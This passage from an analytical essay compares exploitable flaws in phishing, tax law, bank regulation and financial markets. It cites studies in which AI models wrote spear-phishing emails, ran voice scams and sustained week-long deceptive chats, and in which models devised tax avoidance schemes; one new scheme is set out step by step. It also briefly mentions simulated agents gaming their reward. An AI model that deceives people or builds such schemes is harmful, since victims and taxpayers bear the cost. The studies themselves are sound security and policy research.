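The vacation email worked 17 times as often as the password email, and four times as often as the benefits email, which had a similar theme. An organisation's click rate therefore depends on the lure. Companies' own phishing tests often produce much lower click rates than the San Diego average of about 13%. Keepnet (2026), which supplied some of Verizon's data on such tests, reports a median click rate of 1.4% by email and 2% by voice and text message.

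Only 9.7% of the health system's employees clicked on a phishing email in the first month, but 56% had clicked on at least one by the eighth month, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for each email, the figure would have been about 65%, so some employees were more susceptible than others. But the clicks were too widespread to have come from a small gullible group that the health system could have identified and retrained.

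### Messages written by AI

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers from universities, split into four groups of about 25. An ordinary phishing email got clicks from 12% of its group. An email by human experts got clicks from 54%, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote for each recipient. When a person could correct the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

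With so few people, the true rate behind a 54% result could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The experiment is good evidence that a relevant email gets more clicks than an ordinary one, but weak evidence that AI had exactly matched the experts. The volunteers had told the researchers their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so a message about their field would have seemed less strange to them than to most people. But 41 of the 101 neither clicked nor claimed their gift card within a week, and some of them may never have seen the email. The study reappeared as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) with the same click rates, so the later date doesn't mean it tested newer models.

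*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates in a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university. AI-tailored emails got clicks from 10.0% of 3,310 recipients. Generic emails got clicks from about 4%, whether a person or an AI model wrote them. A security researcher who spent seven minutes on each target did best, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails.

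The university had warned its employees that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have lowered all these rates. The AI emails also came from small models run locally. But the human-written emails also did much worse than in the 2024 experiment (24% against 54%), so the choice of participants and the warning probably explain a large part of the difference.

The human writer's advantage disappears when cost is taken into account. The AI campaign cost $150, or about 45 cents per click. The researcher spent almost half an hour per click, which at $30 an hour comes to nearly $15, more than thirty times as much. Both experiments used models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so AI has probably since caught up on quality too.

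More personal detail doesn't always help the attacker. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 US workers saw simulated phishing emails with up to three added layers of detail about their jobs, projects and colleagues. With each layer, the odds that participants said they would click rose by 28%, so all three roughly doubled the odds. But details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to an email made people suspicious. In the German experiment, employees with the most public information about them clicked less than the others. They may have been more careful, or the model may have made poor use of long profiles.

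Francia and colleagues also found that as detail increased, people who didn't intend to click became less likely to report the email and more likely to delete it. Unlike a report, which can warn the whole organisation, a deletion protects only the recipient. If this also happens in real inboxes, tailored emails would fool more people and defenders would take longer to notice them.

### Phone calls and long conversations

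The largest recent study of voice scams is *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each of 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. Across the AI scams, 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure". The rate was 36% for a cloned voice that claimed to be the listener's sister in distress.

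Nobody in this study lost money or gave away a password. Many of the "unsure" group would presumably have refused a real request, so 16.5% looks too high as an estimate of the share of people who would become victims. But a participant listening to a recording is calmer than someone who thinks their sister is in trouble, so the study could also underestimate how often the emotional scams work.

Participants were not good at telling AI voices from human ones. They identified 70% of the AI voices correctly but also took most of the human voices for AI, according to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the study. The summary estimates that a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while the better AI voices would earn $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, an attacker would need 226 to 655 days of continuous calling to recover the cost of building the system.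 AI calling is therefore close to breaking even, and cheaper or more persuasive models would make it profitable.

However, US wages are a poor guide to what existing scammers pay their workers. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work. These gangs run romance scams, in which a worker befriends a target by text over several weeks and a manager then steers the target into a fake investment. About 87% of the staff in one operation did the befriending.

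Gressel and colleagues had 22 participants chat for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. The AI got 46% of them (about ten people) to comply with a request, and the human got 18% (about four). The sample is small, but this is one of the few tests of whether AI can keep up a deception beyond a single message.

The interviews suggest a more general problem with average success rates. Workers ask early on about a target's job, family and investments, and the gang drops anyone who looks unpromising. An operation like this can survive with a success rate of one in 10,000 if first contact takes little enough effort. An attacker who needs one particular finance director to make a transfer can't filter targets this way.

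Live calls also work against organisations. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo and Carvalho, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 240 participants spoke to an AI phone bot. Many revealed sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls. Real attackers used phone calls to compromise dozens of organisations in 2025, according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026).

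### What breach statistics can and cannot say

Verizon found that 31% of breaches with a known way in began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability, the most common first step. Phishing accounted for 16%, credential abuse (logging in with stolen or guessed passwords) for 13%, and pretexting for 6%. Pretexting here means deceiving someone in a live exchange, often by phone, instead of with a single message.

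A year earlier, credential abuse led with 22%, against 20% for software flaws. Its share has since fallen, partly because Verizon began to count pretexting separately, as TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* explains. Phishing's share didn't change. These figures therefore don't show that people have become harder to fool.

Deception's share of breaches can also fall when people are just as easy to deceive. Suppose deception causes 300 breaches a year and software flaws cause 200. If attackers then find better software exploits and raise that 200 to 600, deception's share drops from 60% to 33%, although it still causes 300 breaches. The share also leaves out failed attempts. An attack that works once in a million emails can cause more breaches than a rarely tried one that works half the time.

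The comparison also depends on how the causes are grouped. Phishing and pretexting together account for 22% of these breaches. Some of the stolen passwords behind another 13% also came from deceiving people, while others came from malware or old leaks. Deception therefore led to between 22% and 35% of the breaches, which could be less or more than software's 31%.

Verizon's best-known figure, that 62% of breaches involved a "human element", is even less useful here because it covers more than deception. In the previous year's edition, which DomainTools (2025) summarises, only 23% of breaches involved attempts to manipulate people. The "human element" category also included credential abuse (32%) and errors (14%).

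Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported a different ranking. It found that phishing was again the most common way in during the first quarter of 2026, accounting for more than a third of its cases where the entry method was known. Its clients may differ from Verizon's sample, and one quarter is a short period, but it is not settled that attackers get in more often through software flaws than by deceiving people.

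### Whether this flaw has a patch

The San Diego experiment tested whether training makes employees less likely to click on lures. Employees who clicked saw either an error page or one of four kinds of training. Over the following months, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the group that saw the error page, while the choice of lure changed the click rate by 29 points. Employees who had just completed annual security training clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it.

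One reason is that most employees barely looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later. The training might have helped them, but finishing was voluntary, so more careful employees may have been more likely to finish. Employees became more likely to click with each non-interactive session they finished, probably in part because only people who click often get the chance to finish several.

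Training barely reduced people's susceptibility to deception in this health system, so that susceptibility looks widespread. Training may still help with reporting suspicious emails. DomainTools reports that Verizon's 2025 data showed this benefit, although the click rate remained a concern.

AI can also catch phishing before a person sees it. In the 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and that its gateway blocks half. If a filter wrongly stopped 1% of the legitimate emails among the remaining 15 million, it would block up to 150,000 of them a month.

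The other approach is to assume that people will be fooled and limit what the attacker gains. Phishing-resistant login methods, such as hardware security keys, work only with the genuine website's address, so an employee on a fake site has nothing reusable to give away. A company might also require staff to call a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details, and require two people to approve large payments.

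A table that tracks 10,000 phishing emails, using mostly invented numbers, illustrates why the later stages are a good place to intervene. In this example, training lowers clicks by 10%, close to the 9.5% that Ho and colleagues estimated, while stronger login checks stop 90% of the break-ins that would otherwise succeed.

| Stage | No extra defence | Training | Stronger login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails that reach an inbox | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
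| Clicks | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Passwords entered | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Accounts the attacker gets into | 20 | 18 | 2 |

A click test would rate the training as the better defence, since stronger login leaves the number of clicks unchanged.

How well a login defence works depends on its type. Many organisations ask users to approve each login on their phone, and attackers respond with *prompt bombing*, sending repeated requests until the user approves one. Prompt bombing accounted for 14% of social engineering incidents in Verizon's 2025 data, according to DomainTools. A security key resists it because the owner has to use the key on the device that is logging in. But attackers can get around even a perfect login defence. In the 2025 phone campaign, callers persuaded some employees to authorise an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate application, which an employee can do after logging in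 properly.

Organisations are also slow to install these defences, as they are with software patches. Verizon looked at suppliers whose cloud accounts had missing or badly configured multi-factor login (which requires more than a password) and found that only 23% had fixed the problem completely.

A second approver, like a second sensor, adds little if one deception fools both. Approvers often rely on the same email or on each other's judgement. Drift Protocol required several signatures, but attackers got past this rule by tricking its team into signing in advance.

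### Gullible people in cautious institutions

Heiding and colleagues wrote in 2024 that human cognition is as easy to exploit as it was twenty years ago. The field evidence mostly supports this. A good lure still fools almost a third of a trained workforce, and most employees click on at least one lure within a year. A software update can't fix this weakness, and the cost of writing a new lure has fallen to a few cents.

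An institution can be harder to break into than its employees are to fool. The simulated emails in San Diego drew about 18,800 clicks in eight months, and no hospital could operate if every click like that on a real malicious email caused a disaster. Scott Currie, the health system's security chief, told HealthTech that successful attacks are inevitable, so he concentrates on minimising the risk. Banks took a similar approach long before email, because clerks always made mistakes and some stole.

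Francia and colleagues object to calling users "the weakest link", and point to workload, time pressure and imperfect defences instead. Their objection is partly about fairness, but it also leads to a better way to count flaws. The designers of a payment system can't make clerks immune to deception, but they can decide whether deceiving one clerk is enough to send a million dollars. If the flaw is the procedure that allows this, rather than each clerk's mistake, flaws are much less common and can be fixed. No study has counted how many organisations have such a procedure, but the thousands of breaches in Verizon's data that began with deception suggest that many do.

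Institutional defences give the least protection to people outside institutions. The target of a romance scam can usually transfer their savings without consulting a colleague or getting a second signature, unless their bank questions the payment. An attacker who will accept any victim will always have many such people to target. An attacker who needs access to a well-run bank will probably deceive someone there, but may gain little from that person's mistake.

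## Tax and financial regulation: loopholes in written rules

People can exploit many written rules openly, without the lies a thief needs to get a clerk to send a million dollars.

These loopholes arise because a rule has to define what it covers, usually by naming a legal form. Income tax applies to wages, for example, but not to loans, because a borrower has to pay the money back. Suppose an employer wants to pay a worker £1,000, of which the worker would keep £700 after tax. If the employer instead sets up a trust that lends the worker £1,000, and nobody ever asks for it back, the worker keeps all of it. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, calls this *disguised remuneration*. It made up about 99% of the market in ready-made avoidance schemes in 2020–21 (HMRC, *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)*, 2022).

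If Parliament taxes loans paid in place of wages, the people who sell the schemes can call the payment something else. HMRC has seen payments described as grants, salary advances, annuities and credit facilities. A tax on every transfer of money would cover all of these, but it would also tax people for taking out a mortgage.

Schneier's comparison of loopholes with software vulnerabilities fits these cases well. *A Hacker's Mind* extends it to any rules that people can subvert in unintended ways. *Hacking the Tax Code* also distinguishes vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. One drafting mistake gave bereaved families surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. It was a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to avoid tax.

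### The Double Irish

Schneier's example of a real vulnerability is the "Double Irish", which multinational companies used to avoid tax on foreign profits. It worked because Ireland treated certain companies as resident where their managers controlled them, while the United States treated companies as resident where they were registered. A company registered in Ireland but run from Bermuda was therefore resident in neither Ireland nor the United States for tax purposes, and Bermuda didn't tax its profits.

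In a simplified version with invented numbers, the income moved like this:

1. An American software company gives the foreign rights to its product to Company A, which is registered in Ireland and run from Bermuda.
2. Company A licenses the rights to Company B, which is both registered and run in Ireland.
3. Company B sells $100 of software to European customers and spends $20 on staff and offices.
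4. Company B pays Company A a royalty of $75, which leaves B with a profit of $5.

Ireland taxed the $5 at 12.5%, collecting about 63 cents. Without the royalty, it would have taxed $80 and collected $10. At the US rate of the time, 35%, the same profit earned at home would have cost the group $28. The United States had rules against parking royalties abroad, but another American rule let the group treat B as a branch of A, so US tax law ignored the royalty between them. The group owed US tax on the remaining profit only when it brought the money home, which it could put off for years. A common variant, the "Dutch Sandwich", sent the royalty through a Dutch company to avoid an Irish tax on the payment itself.

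The flaw came from combining the Irish and American definitions of residence. Neither looked obviously wrong on its own, so a count of flaws per page of either tax code would have missed the flaw. Two hundred national tax systems form 19,900 pairs, and schemes can also use three countries. Most pairs probably offer no useful loophole, but nobody is responsible for checking them all.

Ireland closed the Double Irish tax loophole to newly registered companies in January 2015 but let companies already using it continue for six more years, until the end of 2020.

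### Guarantees that kept the risk at the bank

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under the international Basel rules in force before the 2008 crisis, the basic requirement was 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, so a bank with $100 of ordinary corporate loans needed $8 of capital. If the bank instead guaranteed $100 of somebody else's assets for less than a year, and the guarantee counted as help with short-term cash needs, it needed no capital for the guarantee. In 2004, American regulators raised this to a tenth of the normal requirement, or 80 cents.

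Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied the guarantees that banks gave to conduits, separate vehicles they set up to hold assets. The conduits held $1.3 trillion of assets and paid for them by selling short-term debt to investors. The banks guaranteed the assets in a way that reduced their capital requirements but still let investors turn to the banks for repayment.

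Suppose a conduit's $100 of assets fall in value to $90 and investors refuse to renew their loans. The bank pays the investors $100, takes over the assets and loses $10. It would have lost the same $10 by owning the assets directly, but it would have had $8 of capital set aside for them. Eight per cent of $1.3 trillion is $104 billion. This is a rough upper limit on the capital that banks saved, because some assets had lower risk weights and some guarantees needed more capital.

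Acharya and colleagues found that when investors pulled out in 2007, the losses stayed with the banks, and banks with more exposure to conduits had lower stock returns. Banks with less capital had also used the guarantees more, which suggests that they did so partly to save capital. In their 2012 working paper, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez called avoiding the rule "the main motive" for setting up conduits, but in the published version they called it "an important motive". Either way, the banks improved their measured safety without becoming safer, much as Feldt's simulated aircraft got a perfect landing score by overflowing a number.

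### Counting schemes

Nobody knows how many loopholes a tax code contains, but Britain has counted some of the schemes that use them. Since 2004 its disclosure regime, DOTAS, has required people who design and sell certain types of scheme to report them to the tax authority, HMRC. Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) reports 587 notifications in 2004–05, 121 in the year to September 2012 and 77 the year after.

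The number of disclosed schemes that the government countered by changing the law fell even faster, according to Tax Journal's *Anti-avoidance legislation figures*:

| Year beginning June 1 | Schemes countered by a change in the law |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 223 |
| 2006 | 173 |
| 2007 | 101 |
| 2008 | 40 |
| 2009 | 18 |
| 2010 | 17 |

The table counts schemes, which are exploits, and several schemes can use the same flaw. Its resemblance to OpenBSD's shrinking pool of old vulnerabilities may therefore be misleading. The table adds up to 572 schemes, while the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance*, a 2012 report by Britain's public spending watchdog, counts 93 changes to tax law under the regime. The periods don't match exactly, but each change seems to have dealt with about six schemes. HMRC had found 82 variants of a single type, in which a partnership creates an artificial loss for its members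 to set against their other income.

The first year's total was probably high because it included schemes that promoters were already selling. Later totals may be too low because promoters stopped reporting. In *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025), HMRC acknowledged that disclosures had declined and proposed making it a crime not to disclose. HMRC had forced 48 schemes to register under powers it gained in 2021, and said promoters were redesigning schemes to avoid the disclosure rules. Since March 2026, HMRC has also been able to fine people directly for not disclosing, as Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026) explains.

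If several parties report the same scheme, HMRC's *Tax avoidance and disclosure statistics* treat the reports as one disclosure. This is sensible for counting schemes, but it removes the overlap needed to estimate how many schemes remain undisclosed with Geer's second frog method.

New schemes also replace old ones. When Parliament acted against partnership losses in March 2007, promoters developed schemes based on tax relief for interest payments, according to the National Audit Office's report (2012). Parliament legislated against disguised remuneration in 2011, yet about 36,000 people were still using avoidance schemes in 2022–23, and nearly all the schemes on the market involved disguised remuneration. HMRC says these schemes don't work in law, so many of the users may have paid for a scheme whose loophole had already been closed.

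Still, some of the decline is probably real. HMRC says large businesses and reputable advisers have mostly left the market, and only 20 to 30 organisations sell most of the remaining schemes. Large companies' tailor-made arrangements are harder to count. In 2012 these arrangements accounted for most of the tax at risk from large businesses, and different companies sometimes designed similar ones independently.

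### How much tax avoidance costs

HMRC also estimates the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) put avoidance at £0.7 billion in 2023–24, about 1% of the gap and roughly 8p for every £100 of tax due. Carelessness accounted for 31% of the gap.

The estimate depends heavily on method. In March 2025 HMRC still put the cost of marketed schemes at about £0.5 billion, but its June figure was £0.2 billion, after it changed how it estimated avoidance. The total tax gap is also uncertain. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) shows that two years of revisions raised the estimate for 2022–23 from 4.8% to 6.6% of tax due. The revisions added about £15 billion, some twenty times the whole estimate for avoidance.

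Definitions matter even more. HMRC puts cases where it and the taxpayer disagree about what the law means in a separate category, "legal interpretation", which made up 12% of the tax gap in 2023–24. Some of these disputes could involve what an outsider would call a loophole. Tax Research UK's *The UK tax gap is 90 billion a year* (2019) criticised HMRC for leaving out the shifting of corporate profits between countries, as in the Double Irish.

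The tax gap estimate also excludes lawful tax planning. Much of it should be excluded, because Parliament wants people to use reliefs such as tax-free savings accounts. But if lawmakers know that companies are using a relief in an unintended way and decide not to change it, the lost tax no longer counts towards the gap, even though the companies save as much as before.

American figures vary even more widely. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) puts the cost of tax-minimisation schemes to the US government at over $600 billion a year. That is far too high for avoidance alone, because the document it cites covers the whole tax gap, including evasion, mistakes and unpaid bills. If avoidance made up 1% of the American gap, as HMRC estimates it does of the British one, it would cost about $6 billion a year. Schneier quotes an estimate that US companies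 alone avoided nearly $200 billion in tax in 2017, which presumably includes profit shifting that was legal at the time. None of these figures is good enough for ranking tax codes against software.

### Judges who read for purpose

Physics simulators and smart contracts apply their rules exactly as written, but a judge can decide that a scheme fails to comply with a law even though it satisfies the law's wording.

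British judges once read tax law literally, much as a simulator applies its rules. The National Audit Office describes a shift from this literal reading, associated with the Duke of Westminster's case in 1936, to the approach in the Ramsay case of 1981, which allowed courts to consider a series of transactions as a whole.

Ramsay, a farming company, had made a taxable gain and bought a ready-made scheme to create a matching loss. It acquired another company and lent it two equal sums, with the right to lower the interest on one loan and raise it by the same amount on the other. Ramsay used this right, then sold the loan with the higher interest at a profit that it claimed was exempt from tax. The higher interest on that loan also reduced the value of Ramsay's shares in the other company, and Ramsay sold them at a loss that it claimed as a deduction. If the profit and the loss were each £100,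 Ramsay lost only its fees but claimed a £100 deduction. The House of Lords considered the scheme as a whole and ruled that there had been no real loss.

Legislatures have since added general rules of this kind. Britain introduced a general anti-abuse rule in 2013, deliberately limited to the most abusive schemes. Under a 2010 US law, a transaction subject to the *economic-substance* test must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial non-tax reason for it. Under a similar rule in a simulator, the jittering Open Ant's foot movements would have needed a purpose other than earning reward.

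Governments can also change the rules for transactions that have already happened, whereas a software patch cannot undo an earlier break-in. In 2013–14, HMRC raised £22 million by changing rules retrospectively for people who had avoided tax on house purchases.

These defences don't always work. In *Mayes v HMRC* (2011), the taxpayer won even though one judge said "Parliament cannot possibly have intended" the benefits. According to Ross Martin's *HMRC v tax avoidance litigation league table*, HMRC lost a 2024 case in the area where it is most confident, with a ruling that a company's payment into an employee benefit trust was not earnings. HMRC wins most of its avoidance cases, but it chooses which to fight, so its success rate in court probably overstates how many schemes would fail.

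Courts are also slow. In 2012 HMRC had 41,000 open cases on marketed schemes, and a user could keep the disputed tax until HMRC proved its case. Suppose a scheme saves £100,000, costs £10,000 in fees and has a 20% chance of surviving in court. A user who loses has to repay the tax plus £20,000 in interest and penalties. The average user loses £6,000 if HMRC takes every user to court but gains £66,000 if it pursues only one in four, even though the scheme is no better in law. HMRC can now make users of disclosed schemes pay the disputed tax up front, which removes some of the benefit of delay.

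### Loopholes that users lobby to keep

People who benefit from a loophole often have good reason to campaign against closing it, whereas software users rarely campaign against a security patch. If a loophole saves 1,000 companies a total of $1 billion a year, each company gains an average of $1 million. The cost to each of 150 million taxpayers is less than $7, too little to make most people write to their representative.

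Managers of American private equity funds pay the lower capital gains rate on much of what they earn for investing other people's money. Presidents of both parties have promised to end this tax break. In 2022 the Senate dropped a proposal that would only have narrowed it, after an objection from a senator whose vote the bill needed.

Schneier also points out that lobbyists get new loopholes written into law. Such loopholes don't quite fit the definition of a hack in Schneier's *Everything Is Hackable* (2023), which is something that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted. A company can spend money on lobbying for a new loophole or on searching for an existing one, whereas a simulated robot can only search for existing ones.

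### AI as a loophole finder

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed "Shelter Check", which would use AI to find tax schemes before taxpayers do. To test how close AI was to this, Blair-Stanek and colleagues later assembled 36 known US schemes, mostly from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service. Each scheme took a tax expert at least nine hours to work out and verify, and many such experts charge more than $1,000 an hour.

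The researchers gave two models the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a scheme. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview (31%) and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 (19%) would work. As with the robbed contracts in SCONE-bench, these rates don't measure how common loopholes are. The models also didn't have to find the relevant passages among hundreds of thousands of pages.

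One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a shared investment fund and a pair of bets, one of which gains whatever the other loses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund and that one bet gains $100 while the other loses $100. The fund first closes the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss. Other investors then add money until the taxpayer owns only 10%, and the fund closes the winning bet, which gives the taxpayer a $10 gain. The fund breaks even, but the taxpayer has a net loss of $80 to deduct. Because both bets close in the same tax year, the scheme avoids a rule Congress wrote to stop people claiming the loss early. The expert thought it would work under the laws supplied, but no court has ruled on it, and a judge might well question the fund's purpose.

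Models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme clearly no longer worked, then asked newer models whether it was "viable", meaning it had enough legal basis to potentially avoid penalties. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken schemes, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. All three rejected every scheme when asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until this happened, so the perfect score doesn't measure how well the models detect broken schemes.

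If o3 had screened o1-preview's 36 schemes with the error rates it showed on the prepared ones, it would have passed nearly all 11 that worked and about 8 of the 25 that didn't. The share of working schemes would have risen from 31% to about 56%, but an expert would still have had to check about 19 schemes instead of all 36. In practice the screening would probably have gone worse, because the models' grades for freely written schemes agreed poorly with the expert's.

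In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) tested whether AI can find a flaw without knowing what it is for. Lawyers introduced subtle flaws into existing laws through small changes, such as narrowing a definition so that conduct everyone would expect to be illegal became legal. Six models then tried to find the flaws. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, and the worst succeeded less than 2% of the time. Each puzzle had only one accepted answer, so a model that found a different, genuine flaw got no credit.

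Sadler and Sherburn discuss flaws that disrupt government as soon as somebody notices them. Their main example is Australia's constitutional ban on members of parliament who hold a second citizenship. The ban dates from 1901, but in 2017 it turned out to disqualify several sitting members, including the deputy prime minister, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. From this and a few similar cases, they infer that a "vast landscape" of such flaws remains undiscovered. A handful of striking examples can't establish that, though it may be true. The Australian case is also evidence that judges don't always soften a badly fitting rule, because the High Court applied the ban even to members who hadn't known about their second citizenship.

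A different approach is to translate the law into a formal language and let a program search it, as Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles propose in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025). Agents try sequences of legal steps, and an unusually profitable sequence marks a possible loophole. This provides the formal rules and quick feedback that Schneier thought the search lacked in 2021. But the translated law is a simulator, and if it contains a mistake, the program may find a scheme that works only in the translation, which an expert will have to notice. Translating even a few sections of tax law also takes a lot of work.

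All the models in these tests are now well behind the best ones, so the success rates probably understate what the best models can do in late 2026. Better models will help both the people looking for loopholes and the governments trying to close them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 schemes to IRS researchers but published only five, to avoid helping people who want to pay less tax. Governments probably have the best chance to fix loopholes before a law passes, when changing a sentence is easy. HMRC already had a group of 85 people in 2012 whose duties included testing draft laws for loopholes, and AI could do much more of this checking. It would help less with loopholes that lawmakers already know about, such as the Double Irish, which Ireland knowingly let existing users keep for six more years.

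## Financial markets: where competition removes easy profits

In a financial market, people who exploit an error tend to remove it. Chicago Booth's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* gives the example of an investor who buys an ounce of gold in London for $100 and sells it in New York for $150. This is *arbitrage*, profiting from a price difference between equivalent things. The purchases raise the London price and the sales lower the New York price until the difference no longer covers the cost of trading. The Double Irish, by contrast, stayed open until a government closed it, because one company's use of the loophole didn't reduce the saving for the next.

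The *efficient-market hypothesis* generalises this. It holds that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using that information. This implies that traders remove predictable mispricings by exploiting them, without anyone having to write or install a patch. In the working paper of the same name, the economists Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler divide the hypothesis into two claims, that unusual returns are hard to earn and that prices match what assets are really worth. Prices can be wrong even when it is hard to profit from the error.

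### Why some mispricing always remains

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that competition can't remove every pricing error. Finding out what a company is worth costs money. If prices were always right, investors would earn nothing from this research and would stop doing it, and then nothing would keep prices right. Markets therefore settle at what the paper calls an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which the remaining errors are just large enough to pay for the research.

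Suppose a company's shares are worth $50 but trade at $40. Finding this out costs a trader $30,000. Each trader who does the research buys 10,000 shares, which raises the price by $1, and sells them at $50 when the good news becomes public. For simplicity, all of them pay the price reached after the last trader has bought.

| Traders who do the research | Remaining gap | Profit each, before research costs | After $30,000 of research | After $10,000 of research |
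|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 | $90,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| 7 | $3 | $30,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 9 | $1 | $10,000 | −$20,000 | $0 |
| 10 | $0 | $0 | −$30,000 | −$10,000 |

Traders keep joining until there are seven and the gap has shrunk to $3. If AI then cuts the cost of research to $10,000 for one of them, that trader makes $20,000, and the gap stays at $3 because the other traders' costs haven't changed. Once every trader has the same AI, two more join and the gap falls to $1. All nine only break even, so the first trader has lost its advantage even though the AI works as well as before.

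After the change, $30,000 pays for three discoveries instead of one, but each is worth a third as much. As long as everybody has it, cheaper search therefore raises the density of flaws measured per dollar of search without raising earnings per dollar.

### What happened to 97 published predictors

Economists have published many characteristics of companies that seem to predict which stocks will do well, such as a company's size or its recent returns. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For most of them, they simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks that the predictor favoured and sold short the fifth that it liked least. (A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back more cheaply.) Their main estimates imply these average returns:

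| Period | Return per month | Fall from the original sample |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.58% | |
| After those years, before publication | 0.43% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.25% | 58% |

The two falls help separate luck from competition. Researchers who test enough characteristics will find some that worked only by chance, and these should stop working as soon as the original sample ends. Most traders can't compete for the profit until they have read the paper, which came out an average of 56 months after the sample ended. Luck therefore explains at most the first fall, of 26%, and probably less, because some traders will have seen a draft or found the pattern themselves. The further fall of 32 percentage points is McLean and Pontiff's minimum estimate of the effect of publication.

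Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have reduced all such profits even without publication. But the 97 predictors were published in different years, so McLean and Pontiff could compare each one with the others in the same month. In that comparison, returns were still 53% lower after publication. Investors also traded the affected stocks more after publication, and bet more heavily against those with low predicted returns. We would expect these changes if investors were reading the journals.

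Returns hardly changed in the first two years after publication, then fell further in the third and fourth. On average, more than 40% of the original return remained, and more of it survived in stocks that are risky or hard to trade. Some of the remaining return may be compensation for risk rather than a flaw, in which case investors have no reason to trade it away after reading about it.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, seriously challenge the idea that publication causes the decline. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts with no theory behind them, and selected those that predicted returns well enough to pass a standard statistical test. Published predictors kept 53% of their original returns after the sample ended, and the generated ratios kept 51%. If journal readers caused most of the decline, the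 unpublished ratios should have kept much more of their returns.

The timing of both declines suggests that luck doesn't explain them, at least for the strongest patterns. About one worthless ratio in twenty would pass such a test by luck, or roughly 1,400 out of 29,000, but the returns on those ratios would have disappeared once the selection period ended. Chen and colleagues took the groups of ratios that had worked best from 1963 to 1980 and found that they kept their full returns on average from 1981 to 2004, then earned only 40% of the original level. More likely, the patterns were real and traders later competed away most of the profit, with or without help from academics. McLean and Pontiff's 32 points are therefore better evidence for the effect of competition in general than for the effect of publication in particular.

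The decline may also be mostly American. *Anomalies across the globe*, which covers 241 predictors in 39 stock markets, found a reliable fall after publication only in the United States. The paper suggests that barriers to arbitrage can separate markets, so a mispricing that disappears in the US might last in a smaller market.

Predictors of the whole stock market have a worse record than predictors of particular stocks. UCLA Anderson Review describes a paper by Goyal, Welch and Zafirov that retested 46 market-wide predictors and found that many don't hold up. So a count of published mispricings, somewhat like Anthropic's list of candidate bugs, mixes real flaws with false alarms, but a false alarm in finance can take decades of new data to expose.

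### Whether AI speeds up the decay

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company, and simulated buying and short selling stocks based on its answers. The strategy made an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, mainly because prices took a day or two to reflect some kinds of news. Only traders with very low costs, such as professional market makers, could have earned this return.

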